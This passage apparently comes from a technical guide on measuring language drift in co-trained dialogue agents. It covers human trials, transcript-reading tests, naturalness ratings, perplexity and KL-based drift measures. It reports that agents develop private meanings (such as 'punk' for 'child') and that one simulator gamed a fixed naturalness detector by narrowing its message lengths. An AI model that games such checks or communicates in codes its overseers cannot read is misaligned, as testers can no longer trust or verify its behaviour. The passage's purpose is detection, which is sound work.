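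A developer who looked only at in-pair scores (the first column) would have chosen a speaker that was useless to people. The noisy-channel reranker, which people understood best, had only the fifth-highest in-pair score of the seven speakers that learned from the game. Its human score was 3 points above its in-pair score, but that difference is within the margin of error.

The captioning speaker serves as the initial agent. The multi-task speaker with the low captioning weight scored 17 points higher than it with its own listener but 7 points lower with people. The fine-tuned speaker with the penalty scored 2 points higher with its own listener and 9 lower with people. Both losses exceed the margin of error of about 6 points, so these speakers had become harder for people to understand than a model that had never played the game. The noisy-channel reranker gained 6 points with its own listener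 and 8 with people, so joint training can also improve an agent's performance with both kinds of partner.

When a person could see both pictures and choose the most helpful of the existing captions, a human listener picked correctly 97% of the time, so the scores around 70% left room for improvement. The 97% figure comes from only 50 rounds, but it makes it unlikely that the pictures or inattentive participants caused the lower scores.

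The fixed listener was a good stand-in for people. Its score was within 5 points of the human score for every speaker in the table except the fine-tuned one with the penalty, which it scored 8 points too high. This is encouraging for tests with held-out simulators, but the fixed listener was a small network that had learned little beyond the human captions, so it was less able than a frontier model to interpret odd English.

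#### What the comparison leaves open

The researchers made it harder for participants to learn one speaker's habits. They divided the speakers into three groups and ran a separate session for each, in which participants saw messages from a randomly chosen member of the group. But the speakers in each group were similar. The fine-tuned and multi-task speakers shared one session, and the captioning speaker and the rerankers shared another. Participants could therefore have grown used to a style of broken English common to one group, or have stopped trying to understand it. The comparison between the captioning speaker and the multi-task speakers also crosses two sessions, so differences between the sessions could have affected it. Mixing all the speakers in one session would have avoided this.

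Lazaridou and colleagues also trained four of the speakers with the fixed listener instead of a learning one. These speakers are the control agents recommended in the previous section.

| Speaker | People's score after training with a learning listener | People's score after training with the fixed listener |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, with penalty | 69% | 75% |
| Multi-task, low captioning weight | 71% | 68% |
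| Simpler reranker | 81% | 86% |
| Noisy-channel reranker | 86% | 87% |

Two speakers did 5 or 6 points better after training with the fixed listener, but the margin of error is about that large. So the evidence that a learning partner made these speakers less clear to people is weaker than the drops alone suggest.

The multi-task speaker is the most instructive case. With a learning listener, it scored 94% in its pair and 71% with people. With the fixed listener, it scored 80% and 68%. The learning listener nearly doubled the drop, from 12 points to 23, but people understood the two versions about equally well. It added about 14 points of in-pair success that didn't carry over to other partners. A large drop can therefore mean that the pair has gained a private advantage on top of ordinary communication, while people understand the speaker as well as before.

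### GuessWhich and the wrong half of the team

In *Evaluating Visual Conversational Agents via Cooperative Human-AI Games*, Chattopadhyay, Yadav and colleagues (2017) found that progress between two AIs did not carry over to games with people. They started with two networks built by earlier researchers. The questioner tried to identify a hidden photograph by asking about it, and the answerer could see the photograph. Both had learned from human conversations and then trained together by reinforcement learning. When the questioner ranked about 10,000 photographs by how likely each was to be the hidden one, joint training had moved the correct photograph from around 1,000th to around 500th.

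In the new game, GuessWhich, people took the questioner's place. Each player saw a pool of similar photographs and a one-line caption, asked nine questions, and then clicked on photographs until they found the right one. 28 people completed ten games with the answerer as it was before joint training, and 28 did so with the version after it. Players needed an average of 6.86 guesses with the earlier version and 7.19 with the later one, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.44).

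The researchers also tested the networks with each other and reported the average number of guesses in a small cross-play matrix, where lower is better.

| Questioner | Answerer before joint training | Answerer after joint training |
|---|---|---|
| People | 6.9 | 7.2 |
| Network before joint training | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Network after joint training | 4.7 | 4.7 |

Joint training improved the pair but did not help people, because the improvement was mostly in the questioner, which the trial replaced with a person. The trained questioner needed 4.7 guesses with either answerer, whereas a private code would have helped only with an answerer that had also learned it. Before reinforcement learning the questioner tended to repeat questions, and afterwards its questions had more to do with what was in the picture. Training the answerer reduced the number of guesses by at most 0.3.

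The human scores fit this explanation. With their margins of error combined, the effect of the answerer's training could be anywhere from about 0.4 fewer guesses to 1.1 more. A gain of 0.9 guesses, as in the all-network team, is therefore unlikely, but a gain of 0.3 is possible. To test whether the trained questioner's language had drifted, people would have had to answer *its* questions, which Chattopadhyay and colleagues suggested as future work.

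Their precautions are still worth copying. Each person could play only ten games, because earlier research had shown that people predict an AI's answers better as they get to know it. Even so, players adjusted by relying heavily on yes-or-no questions, which may have suited the answerer, and some sent single words such as "people".

The analysis handles dropouts less well. It discarded the roughly 23% of people who started the ten games but didn't finish them. If a confusing agent drives more people away, those who remain will be the ones who cope with it best, and its score will look too good. Testers should report the number of dropouts for each system, and should normally count a booking that a caller abandons in frustration as a failure.

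### Human tests of current models

Mi, Ma and colleagues (2026) made a more recent comparison in *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable*. Their agent, built on a language model that can process images, directs a household robot. Some instructions are ambiguous. If the user asks for a snack and there are two different doughnuts on the table, for example, the agent has to ask which one to bring. They trained the agent by reinforcement learning with a simulated user, a Gemini model that followed instructions and did not learn during the training.

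On 50 such tasks, the agent succeeded 27 times (54%) with a human user and 29 times (58%) with the simulator. With so few tasks, the margin of error on this 4-point drop is about 19 points either way if we treat the two sets of results as independent, so the true drop could be much larger. The test was still worth running because the human's replies were much shorter, averaging 4.3 words against the simulator's 30.2. The agent handled the shorter replies fairly well, and its extra failures came mainly when a reply did not single out one object.

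Those failures concern the agent's understanding of the person. The test reveals much less about whether the person understood the agent, because the agent had little to ask. In separate trials on a physical robot, it asked the user an average of 0.55 questions per ambiguous task. An agent with a serious private code could pass a test in which it writes so little. The simulator also never changed during reinforcement learning, so no such code could have formed then.

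Few results with human partners exist for language models that were trained together. Yu and colleagues found a gain with real users after training with a population of simulators, the 283-person trial in the previous section used only frozen simulators, and Vaduguru and colleagues trained only the speaker. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have replaced one model in a single jointly trained pair with people and compared the result with the pair's own score.

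That study will need the initial agent as a control, because language models can be better listeners than people even without joint training. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026) found that models prompted to describe pictures in unusual ways often understood the descriptions better than people did.

### Giving transcripts to outside readers

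To find out whether people understand what the trained pair write to each other, the tester can give saved transcripts to people who took no part in the conversations. A live trial cannot show this, because a person who takes the simulator's place changes the conversation from the first reply. Transcript readers cannot clear up a misunderstanding by asking for clarification, and many people can read the same message.

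The simplest test is to have readers choose what a message refers to, as the human listeners did in the picture game. For the booking agent, a reader could see "The usual table?" and choose whether the agent wants to know the date, the number of guests, the seating or the caller's name. The score is objective and the chance level is 25%. But the options give hints, so someone who would never have thought of seating may choose it by elimination.

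Asking readers to restate the message in their own words removes the hints. Most would probably write something like "Do you want the table you normally have?", which is a sensible but wrong reading. Judges then have to decide whether each restatement matches what the agent uses the message for. They should not know which system wrote the message, and at least two should mark each restatement, because it is easy to be generous to a vague one.

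Readers can also read the conversation up to the caller's "Yes" and predict which table the agent will book. The transcript shows which table it booked, so no judge is needed. If "Yes" has come to mean the terrace, the agent will book the terrace every time, but readers who don't know the code and guess evenly between the two tables will be right about half the time.

Testers can similarly ask readers to predict the simulator's reply. After "Our kitchen closes at ten", few readers would predict that the caller will ask for another day. Prediction is therefore useful for detecting pragmatic drift, where a reader can restate a message accurately and still miss what the partner takes from it.

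Prediction has a weakness, which is that it tests readers' grasp of tactics as well as language. In the bargaining game, a reader may understand an offer of three balls but not know whether the other player will accept it. The test works best for acts that should follow directly from the words, such as recording a booking or writing down an agreed division. Readers' wrong predictions about the initial agent and the human clerk show how hard the task is without any private language.

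### What outsiders miss when people talk

Outsiders miss things in human conversations too, so perfect comprehension by outsiders is the wrong standard. Vaduguru and colleagues give the example of a visitor who is told to go to "the eighth floor patio of the computer science building" on the first visit and just "the patio" on the second. Someone who read only the second message might go to the wrong patio, even though shortening the description isn't language drift.

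*Understanding by Addressees and Overhearers* (Schober and Clark, 1989) sets out the human baseline by comparing addressees, whom the speaker was talking to, with overhearers, who listened but could not take part. Unlike addressees, overhearers cannot stop the speaker to settle what a phrase means, so they have to rely on whatever explanation satisfied the addressee. *Idiosyncratic but not opaque* (Boyce, Prystawski and colleagues, 2025) summarises this study and later ones. Outsiders were less accurate than the original partners but far above chance, and Schober and Clark's overhearers did better when they heard the whole game than when they started in the third round.

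Boyce and colleagues measured how much outsiders understand from text alone. They took transcripts of games in which groups of two to six people described the same 12 abstract shapes to each other over six rounds. In one experiment, 60 new participants each read 60 transcripts out of context and chose the shape being described. They were right 62% of the time, compared with 8.3% for guessing. Descriptions from the last round tended to be harder to understand than those from the first, though the difference was clear only in a follow-up experiment. The nicknames that groups settled on were therefore peculiar to them, but most still had some visible connection to the shape.

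Accuracy varied more between shapes than between readers, so a reading test with only a handful of items could give badly wrong results however many people took it. CLIP, a model that matches text with images, was a mediocre substitute for human readers. It chose correctly for 31% of descriptions without further training, and its best trained version reached 55%. In a separate check, the trained version's confidence in the right answer was only modestly related to how many people chose that answer (a correlation of 0.33). Newer models would presumably score higher, but a high score would not guarantee that the same messages are difficult for them as for people.

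To apply the baseline to agents, a tester can have pairs of people do the agents' task, then give the human and agent transcripts to the same readers. Suppose that human partners understand each other 98% of the time and readers follow 80% of their messages, while the co-trained agents understand each other 95% of the time and readers follow 55%. The human gap is 18 points and the agents' gap is 40, so the agents' gap is 22 points larger. The tester should wait until the end to tell readers whether their answers are right, because earlier feedback would teach them the agents' code. Boyce and colleagues gave their participants feedback after every choice, which suited the purpose of their study.

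The two cases also differ in when the convention forms. Two people build a nickname during their conversation, so an outsider who reads from the beginning can watch it shrink from a full description. A co-trained agent brings its private meanings from training and can use them in its first message. The tester can therefore show some readers a single late message and others the same message with the whole conversation before it. The earlier turns should make human shorthand much easier to follow. If they make little difference to how well readers follow the agent's messages, its wording probably comes from training.

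## Naturalness ratings and perplexity

Comprehension tests need human participants and questions with known answers. It is quicker to check whether an agent's messages still read like ordinary language. The tester can ask people to rate the messages or use a language model to calculate how predictable they are. Both methods can detect structural drift, as in "table table Friday four terrace yes yes", but neither measures whether the words have kept their meaning.

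### What raters react to

Ratings of how natural an agent sounds depend on more than its wording. Callers who tried the six restaurant systems of Shi and colleagues also rated how natural the replies were, out of 5. The scores ranged from 3.59 to 4.33, with margins of error of about 0.2, even though all six systems used the same human-written templates.

Naturalness ratings largely followed success: the two systems that solved the most problems for callers scored highest, and the one that solved the fewest scored lowest. Across the six systems, the correlation between success and naturalness is 0.88. Shi and colleagues suggest that people were rating the system's overall performance. Some may also have objected to badly chosen messages, since even a well-written question sounds unnatural when it is asked for the third time. Under either explanation, the ratings reflect more than the wording.

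Narrowing the question to fluency did not solve the problem. Ten volunteers read dialogues by the six simulated customers and rated fluency, defined as the language quality within each message. Two of these customers reused sentences from the same collection of real dialogues, yet one scored 4.40 and the other 3.50. The volunteers saw whole dialogues, so they may have mistaken a misplaced human sentence for bad English.

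Co-training can raise an agent's success while its English gets worse, so ratings from satisfied callers could hide the decline. To prevent this, raters should see single messages without the outcome of the dialogue. The messages should come from the co-trained agent, the initial agent and a human clerk, in random order and without labels.

Other raters should read whole conversations, because some faults appear only there. "The usual table?" sounds natural by itself, but it is an odd thing to say to someone who has just mentioned that this is their first visit. A rater who sees one message at a time could also easily miss that a simulated user reveals what it wants too quickly. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) found that real chatbot users revealed 56% of what they wanted in their first message, while two language models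 playing users revealed 70% to 77%.

### Questions and scales

Asking raters whether text is fluent is different from asking whether a person wrote it. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) used a three-point scale for fluency. A score of 0 meant highly unnatural text, such as incomprehensible or repetitive sentences, 1 meant noticeable errors or awkward phrasing, and 2 meant almost perfect. Raters were told to ignore relevance, completeness and how informative the text was. This wording suits a test for structural drift because it defines each score and excludes the most likely distractions.

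The second question is harder to interpret. In *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026), 20 people read customer-service transcripts and rated each customer as a person, a bot or unclear. They judged real customers to be human 80.0% of the time, a new simulator 80.4% and an older simulator 46.5%. Without the real customers for comparison, the new simulator would have seemed to fail to pass as human about one time in five.

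A language model can also write excellent English that doesn't sound like a customer's. When Gul and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Sol play the user, at least one of three automatic detectors classified only 10.2% of its conversations as human. A dialogue agent built on such a model would probably fail the human-or-bot question even before co-training, so only a change from the initial agent's score would be evidence of drift.

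Comparing messages in pairs removes some of the effect of differences between tasks. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) compares 998 real chatbot messages with a language model's reconstruction of each. A second model, GPT-5 Mini, scored each message on its own for brevity, informality and how gradually it gave information. The real messages averaged 4.07 and the reconstructions 2.94. The real message scored higher in 63.2% of pairs, tied in 24.9% and scored lower in 11.8%. Leaving out ties would raise the real messages' share of wins to 84%, so a report should include the ties.

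For a booking agent, each pair could contain the initial agent's message and the co-trained agent's message at the same point in the same conversation. Raters would see both at once, in random order, and choose the more natural one or neither. People often find this easier than deciding whether a message deserves a 3 or a 4. However, a win rate shows only which agent sounds better, and both could sound unnatural, so some pairs should include a message from the clerk.

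### Do the raters agree?

Raters can agree often just because almost every message deserves the same score. If two raters each call 90% of messages natural, choosing them at random, they will still agree on 82%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this in the same way as the earlier correction for guessing in reference games:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Macocco and colleagues used a version that gives partial credit for near misses to compare their ratings with a language model's. For fluency, the ratings matched exactly on 1,004 of 1,188 texts, and kappa was 0.62. For whether a text mentioned a required topic, they matched on 992, but kappa was 0.78. Chance agreement must have been higher for fluency, probably because most of the texts were fluent.

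Human-likeness is difficult to rate consistently. For *VISTA* (2026), a toolkit for building simulated users, two graduate students rated the simulated users' messages on human-likeness, coherence and consistency with the user's goal. Their average kappa across the three was 0.45, which the paper calls moderate agreement. With raters this inconsistent, confirming a small difference between two agents takes many ratings.

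With more than two raters, a tester can correlate each rater's scores with the average of the others' scores, then average the correlations. This also exposes a single rater who understood the question differently. *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (2026) used this method with five raters who did not know which conversations were human. On a larger scale, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* had three separate groups of people rate the agent on six qualities, including human-likeness. The agreement between groups shows how closely an automatic rater could be expected to match people. But these participants had just used the agent, so success could have influenced their ratings, as it apparently did in the restaurant trial.

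### How to calculate perplexity

Perplexity replaces the rater with a reference language model, which reads a message from left to right and gives the probability of each word after the ones before it. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) gives the standard formula. For a message of *T* words, where *p*ₜ is the probability of word number *t*,

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₜ) ÷ *T*), with the sum running over all *T* words.

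Suppose a four-word message has word probabilities of 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.25. Their natural logarithms are −1.609, −2.303, −2.996 and −1.386, which add up to −8.294. Dividing by 4 and reversing the sign gives 2.0735, so the perplexity is exp(2.0735), or about 7.95. Multiplying the probabilities instead gives 0.00025, or 1 in 4,000, and the fourth root of 4,000 is also about 7.95.

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) explains what the number means. A perplexity of *k* means that the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among *k* equally likely options. In the example, the model was about as uncertain at each word as someone guessing the result of an eight-sided die. (Real models split some words into smaller pieces, called tokens, and calculate the average over those.)

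### Choosing the reference model

The agent should not score its own messages. *Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2026) reports that when one model both wrote and scored text, the text it had written most freely often had the lowest perplexity, while human writing generally had higher perplexity. A co-trained agent would likewise give its own private phrases a high probability, since it has learned to write them. Macocco and colleagues used a separate model for scoring because they could not assume that the models they had altered still gave sensible probabilities.

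The tester has to compute all perplexities with the same reference model. *Uncovering the Fragility of Trustworthy LLMs through Chinese Textual Ambiguity* (2025) warns against comparing perplexities directly between models or datasets, because they depend heavily on the model's training data. If two agents score 20 and 15 under different reference models, the scores do not show which agent writes more natural English.

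Length and topic also affect perplexity. Macocco and colleagues pushed models to write about carrots. One output, "What is the sound of the carrot?", had a perplexity of 50.31, while another, which repeated "carrots are carrot" six times, had a perplexity of 4.29. The question is good English, but it puts "carrot" in an unusual place and is too short to provide much context. The repetitive text has a lower perplexity because it is easy to predict after the first few words, even though it is nonsense.

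This is a serious problem for booking agents, which write many short messages. Scoring each message with the conversation before it gives the reference model some context. The tester should also use the same booking goals for every agent and compare messages of similar length. Otherwise, a change from "Would you like to sit inside or on the terrace?" to "Inside or terrace?" could look like a loss of grammar when the agent has only become briefer.

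Across 48 combinations of model and steering method, Macocco and colleagues found zero correlation between perplexity and a language model's fluency ratings. A much simpler measure, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, had a correlation of 0.81 with those ratings. The steering methods often caused repetition, which this ratio measures directly, so it may work less well for other kinds of bad English.

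*On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) combines the two ideas. It takes the share of two-word sequences that are distinct, squares it, and divides the result by the natural logarithm of perplexity, so a higher score is better. In the repetitive carrot text, only 3 of the 17 two-word sequences are distinct, which gives (3 ÷ 17)² ÷ ln 4.29 = 0.02. In the question, all six are distinct, which gives 1 ÷ ln 50.31 = 0.26. The measure therefore ranks the two texts correctly. It would not help with "The usual table?", which contains no repetition.

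### Lower is not always more natural

Human writing is less predictable than much of what language models produce. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) asked three current models to improve 300 personal stories, then measured the perplexity of the originals and the revisions with GPT-2, a small older model. The original stories averaged 22.8, while the revisions by GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 17.7, 20.7 and 21.8. The models used a wider vocabulary, but in more predictable ways.

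The difference can be much larger. *Please Make it Sound like Human* (2026) tested models that rewrite AI-generated text in a human style. The human examples had a perplexity of 23.69 and one model's output had 9.03, again measured with GPT-2. Treating lower perplexity as better would rank that output above the human writing it was supposed to imitate.

The right comparison for a co-trained agent is a human clerk's messages from the same task. If the clerk scores 24, the initial agent 17 and the co-trained agent 40, the co-trained agent's English has probably deteriorated. If the co-trained agent scores 8, it may be repeating a few fixed phrases, as one version of the telesales agent did.

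With enough human messages, a tester can also compare whole collections of text. *DIAL* (2025) compared simulated users with real ones using MAUVE, which measures how closely the distribution of generated text matches that of human text. This can reveal a loss of variety that averaging scores message by message would reward. In *DIAL*, the simulator's wording became more varied as its training set grew from 10,000 to 40,000 samples, then less varied as the set grew to 160,000 and common patterns displaced rarer ones.

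Averaging can also hide a single strange word. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) studied models that copy strings of zeros and ones. They proved that if a common type of model copies arbitrarily long stretches of one string with complete confidence, there must be other strings that it copies wrongly while the logarithm of its perplexity approaches zero. Their proof concerns the choice between models, but averaging causes a similar problem for a tester. If every word in a message has a probability of 0.25 except one with a probability of 0.001, the odd word raises perplexity from 4 to 6.95 in a ten-word message, but only to 4.47 in a 50-word message. Listing the least likely word in each message along with the average would make such cases easier to find.

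### Measuring in the other direction

Shi and colleagues compared perplexity with human ratings of their simulated customers. Perplexity had a correlation of 0.95 with how varied people found the language and −0.21 with how fluent they found it, though the second correlation was not statistically significant. Shi and colleagues concluded that perplexity is a good guide to diversity but not to fluency.

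However, they calculated perplexity in an unusual way. For each simulated customer, they trained a small model on its text to predict each word from the previous two, then measured the model's perplexity on 5,000 messages from people. The score therefore shows how poorly a model trained only on the simulator's language predicts human language.

The results also come from only six simulators. The two that reused real sentences had perplexities of about 30 and diversity ratings of about 4, while the other four had perplexities below 14 and ratings below 3. The correlation of 0.95 mostly reflects the gap between these two groups. For the correlation with fluency, an approximate 95% confidence interval runs from −0.87 to 0.73, which includes both strong negative and strong positive correlations.

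Measuring how well a simulator predicts people's messages can still be useful. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) reports that simulated users trained on real users' messages predicted further messages from people better than ordinary chat models did, with the largest difference on the first message of a conversation. An average over all turns would have hidden this pattern, so perplexity is worth reporting separately for each turn.

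A recent formal definition of language drift uses the same direction. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, define drift as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between human language and the model. In terms of a booking clerk's messages, this is

drift = average of ln *P*(human) − average of ln *P*(agent),

where *P*(human) is the probability that a human clerk would write a given message at that point, and *P*(agent) is the probability that the agent would. Both averages are over messages that people actually wrote.

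Nobody can calculate the drift itself, because *P*(human) is unknown. But the first average is the same for the initial agent and the co-trained one, so it cancels when we subtract one drift from the other. The *increase* in drift is therefore the average fall in the log probability that the agent assigns to the clerk's messages. If the initial agent assigned "Inside or on the terrace?" a probability of 0.02 and the co-trained agent assigns it 0.0001, that message contributes ln(0.02 ÷ 0.0001) = 5.3 to the average. This calculation requires both agents' probabilities and a set of human conversations, but no reference model.

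This measure also counts harmless loss of variety as drift. An agent that always asks "Inside or outside?" will give every other phrasing a low probability, so it will seem to have drifted far even though any caller would understand it. Ordinary perplexity has the opposite weakness, since it improves when an agent repeats one common phrase. Using both measures would help a tester distinguish an agent that has become monotonous from one that has become strange.

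Sullivan and Koller did not use this subtraction. They trained small language models to solve arithmetic problems and had other models read part of the working and guess the final answer. Llama's and Gemma's working was harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after training on worked examples. Qwen's showed almost no difference. Qwen could already solve many of the problems, and about two-thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop after giving an answer.

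They also ran each kind of training with five random seeds. Llama and Gemma models from different reinforcement-learning runs had more trouble following each other's working than models trained on worked examples. This suggests that runs starting from the same language model can diverge, at least when the task requires new behaviour. The result is not direct evidence about dialogue, because each model was trained alone and was not rewarded for being understood.

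### A translation game that changed English

Most dialogue tasks have no single correct message to compare with the agent's. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) avoided this problem with a translation game. One small neural network translated a French sentence into English, and a second translated that English into German. The French sentences were picture captions that people had also written in English and German, so the researchers could check both translations against human text.

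Both networks first learned to translate from transcripts of talks. They then trained together on the captions. The second network learned to produce the correct German from whatever message it received. The first network's reward was the log probability that the second assigned to the correct German sentence. This training did not use the English captions, so the first network could write anything that helped the second.

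Lee and colleagues scored the translations with BLEU, which measures how much a translation overlaps with a human one. It calculates the share of the translation's single words, and of its two-, three- and four-word sequences, that also appear in the human version. The score is the geometric average of these four shares, with a penalty for translations that are too short, and runs from 0 to 100. In the English column below, a drop means the messages moved away from the intended sentences. The joint training results are averages of three runs.

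| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on the game | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Only the second network learns | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both learn, no added reward | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Language-model reward (Wikipedia) | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Language-model reward (picture captions) | 25.05 | 27.66 |
| Language-model reward (Wikipedia) and images | 23.65 | 27.87 |
| Language-model reward (picture captions) and images | 26.24 | 27.86 |

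Joint training raised the German score by 8.2 points and cut the English score by 14.8 points, more than half of its original value. When the first network stayed fixed and only the second learned, the German score still rose by 6.1 points, so letting the English change added only 2.1 points.

The messages were sometimes obviously broken. For a caption about an old man in a black jacket looking at a table, the first network wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table table table table table table". The second network still produced a sensible German sentence about an older man in black clothing looking at a table. Without a limit on length, the first network tended to repeat the same word, so the researchers limited each message to the length of the French original.

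Some words had also changed meaning. In one model, "punk" had come to mean "child". The model wrote "punk" for 15 of the 35 development set captions whose human English version contained "child". The training data never used "punk" in this sense, so the networks must have invented it. The German score did not reveal the problem. For one picture, the first network wrote "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken", and the second correctly wrote in German that a child was sitting on a rock.

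### Rewarding the agent for sounding like English

Lee and colleagues then gave the first network a second reward, the log probability of its message under a separate language model. This amounts to rewarding low perplexity, except that the reward used the message's total log probability instead of the average per word.

With a language model trained on Wikipedia, the English score rose from 12.38 to 21.63, recovering about 60% of what it had lost. With one trained on picture captions, it rose to 25.05, recovering about 86%. With one trained on both, it reached only 23.60. The kind of text the language model was trained on therefore mattered more than the amount. Models trained with the language-model reward alone used far too many quotation marks, which are common in many language-modelling datasets but rare in captions.

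The German score rose too, so the reward for ordinary English did not make the pair less successful. This is compatible with a theorem by Sullivan and Koller, who proved that for any limit on drift, a looser limit allows a higher expected reward. Their theorem concerns the best result that any model could achieve, and training rarely gets close to that. They acknowledge that it does not establish how much a practical limit would reduce the reward. In the translation game, the language-model reward probably helped by keeping the first network from settling on poor codes.

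The language-model reward was much better at restoring grammar than content. Lee and colleagues counted how often the first network used a word that appeared in the human translation. The reward raised this rate from 57% to 72% for words such as "the" and "a", but only from 38% to 39% for nouns. For adjectives, the rate fell from 32% to 21%. In the example of the old man, the new message was mostly good English but no longer described the jacket as black.

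To preserve the messages' content, the researchers added a third reward for matching the picture, as scored by a model trained to pair images with captions. With the Wikipedia language model, this raised the English score from 21.63 to 23.65. But during training, a reference model also trained on Wikipedia assigned slightly higher probability to the messages produced without the image reward. A tester using only that probability would have chosen the version without the image reward, which had drifted further from the intended English.

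The two-point difference in BLEU is weak evidence, because results varied by one to two points from run to run and there were only three runs of each kind. BLEU also gives a correct paraphrase a lower score for using different words. Still, adding images raised the English score with all four language models the researchers tried. They found no reassigned words like "punk" in the versions with images, but found a few with the language-model reward alone.

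A simple count of repeated words would have ranked the versions correctly. In the captions, 87% of the first network's words were distinct before the game, compared with 65% after joint training without added rewards, 78% with the language-model reward and 84% with images as well. This supports the advice to use such a count alongside perplexity, although it would not have revealed that "punk" meant "child".

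### When the test was part of the training

Once an agent has been trained to achieve a good naturalness score, the score is no longer an independent test. Low perplexity under the language model used in the reward shows only that the training achieved its objective. Many current training methods also penalize moving away from the initial model, which has a similar effect because it discourages messages to which that model assigns low probability. A language model from the same family as the agent may also have the same weaknesses. In the picture game of Lazaridou and colleagues, the speaker trained with such a penalty still became harder for people to understand.

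Gul and colleagues measured how naturalness changes when it is used as a reward. They trained a simulated chatbot user to imitate real users, then used reinforcement learning to train it to convey its goal and sound natural. Three automatic detectors then estimated whether its messages came from a person. A conversation passed if at least one detector gave it a score of 0.5 or more.

| Naturalness reward | Conversations that passed |
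|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 68.2% |
| None (after reinforcement learning) | 42.0% |
| Language model rates it from 1 to 5 | 14.0% |
| Language model compares it with a real conversation | 24.5% |
| Detector trained once | 11.3% |
| Detector retrained every 25 steps | 71.8% |

Three of the four naturalness rewards made the simulator sound less natural than it sounded without one. When the detector was trained only once, the simulator learned to earn the reward reliably by keeping message lengths and the number of turns within a narrow range. In early experiments, this took fewer than 75 training steps. Retraining the detector on the simulator's latest conversations stopped such exploits from working.

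Even the successful version did not improve on every measure. One of the three detectors was trained separately on each simulator's conversations, so it could learn that simulator's habits. The average probability it gave to a conversation being real fell from 25.3% before reinforcement learning to 9.4% after it, compared with 96.4% for real conversations. But the share of text classed as human by Pangram, a commercial detector that had not trained on these simulators, rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, compared with 85.1% for real conversations. Using only one detector would therefore have been misleading about whether the simulator had become more natural.

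A tester can adapt this approach by training a new detector after co-training to distinguish the co-trained agent's messages from the initial agent's in the same situations. If it succeeds, the phrases it relies on most are good candidates for a comprehension test. The detector would probably detect a sudden increase in the word "punk". But if an agent had swapped "inside" and "terrace", and callers wanted each equally often, the detector could not detect the swap from the messages alone.

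## Finding changed meanings in fluent text

A message can be fluent and true and still mean something to the training partner that nobody else would take from it. Lazaridou and colleagues showed this most clearly with a speaker that could not write its own messages. In their picture game, the simpler reranker chose each message from up to five captions that people had written for the target picture, so every message was fluent and described the target correctly.

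The listener trained alongside the speaker, as before. In the most restricted version, the game's rewards could change only one part of the speaker, the component that chose the caption. In the other versions, the rewards also changed the vision networks, which turn each picture into the numbers that the speaker and the listener use.

| What the game could change | Training partner's success | People's success | Gap (points) |
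|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of caption | 88% | 92% | −4 |
| Choice of caption and the speaker's vision | 92% | 90% | 2 |
| Choice of caption and both players' vision | 96% | 88% | 8 |

As the game was allowed to change more of the pair, the two agents did better together, but people did worse with the same speaker. The 4-point fall with people is weak evidence by itself, because it is about as large as the margin of error if each speaker had 400 human judgements, as in the main trial. The gap between the partner's score and people's is stronger evidence, since it widened at both steps, by 12 points in total. After correction for chance, people missed 8 ÷ 46 = 17% of what the last speaker conveyed to its partner.

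Lazaridou and colleagues use this gap to measure pragmatic drift. It requires human listeners, and it gives one score per speaker, which can't be used to identify the particular messages that changed meaning. Zero is also the wrong baseline. People beat the trained listener by 4 points in the most restricted version, so a pair could develop a few private meanings before the gap rose above zero, and so the change in the gap during training is more informative than its size.

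### Why "Mike has a hat" passes every check on the text

In this experiment, the sentence "Mike has a hat" was true of both pictures but still led the trained listener to the target. A fluency score cannot flag the sentence, because a person wrote it. A check against the target picture cannot flag it either, because Mike does have a hat. Nor can a measure of word overlap with the human captions, because the sentence is one of those captions.

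The only odd thing is that the partner succeeded. A captioning model, which estimates how likely a person would be to write a given caption for a given picture, can show how much the sentence should help. For a listener who knows only English,

chance of picking the target = P(message | target) ÷ [P(message | target) + P(message | other picture)].

If "Mike has a hat" has a probability of 0.002 for each of two pictures, a partner relying on the caption's ordinary meaning has a 50% chance of picking the target. A partner that regularly does better must be getting information from somewhere else, probably from the choice of caption. When several captions are true, the pair could settle on sending the one about the hat whenever the target is the darker picture.

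One correct answer proves little, because a guess would be right half the time. A tester would have to collect the messages that fit both pictures about equally well and measure the partner's accuracy on only those. If the partner picks correctly in 80 out of 100 such rounds, luck is not a plausible explanation.

Sullivan and Koller make a similar argument about the reasoning that language models write before an answer. They argue that if this reasoning would lead a human reader to the wrong answer but the model gives the right one, the reasoning must have moved away from its original meaning. The argument holds only if the model uses its written reasoning to reach the answer, which a tester has to check separately.

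### Scores based on the picture or on human descriptions

Lazaridou and colleagues calculated four scores for each message. One was its log probability under an ordinary language model, which measures structural drift. Another, for semantic drift, was its log probability under a captioning model that could see the target picture. "The tent is in the tree" is a normal English sentence, but it should be an unlikely caption for a picture of a tent on the grass. For a booking agent, the equivalent would be a model that is trained on a human clerk's messages and can see the booking record.

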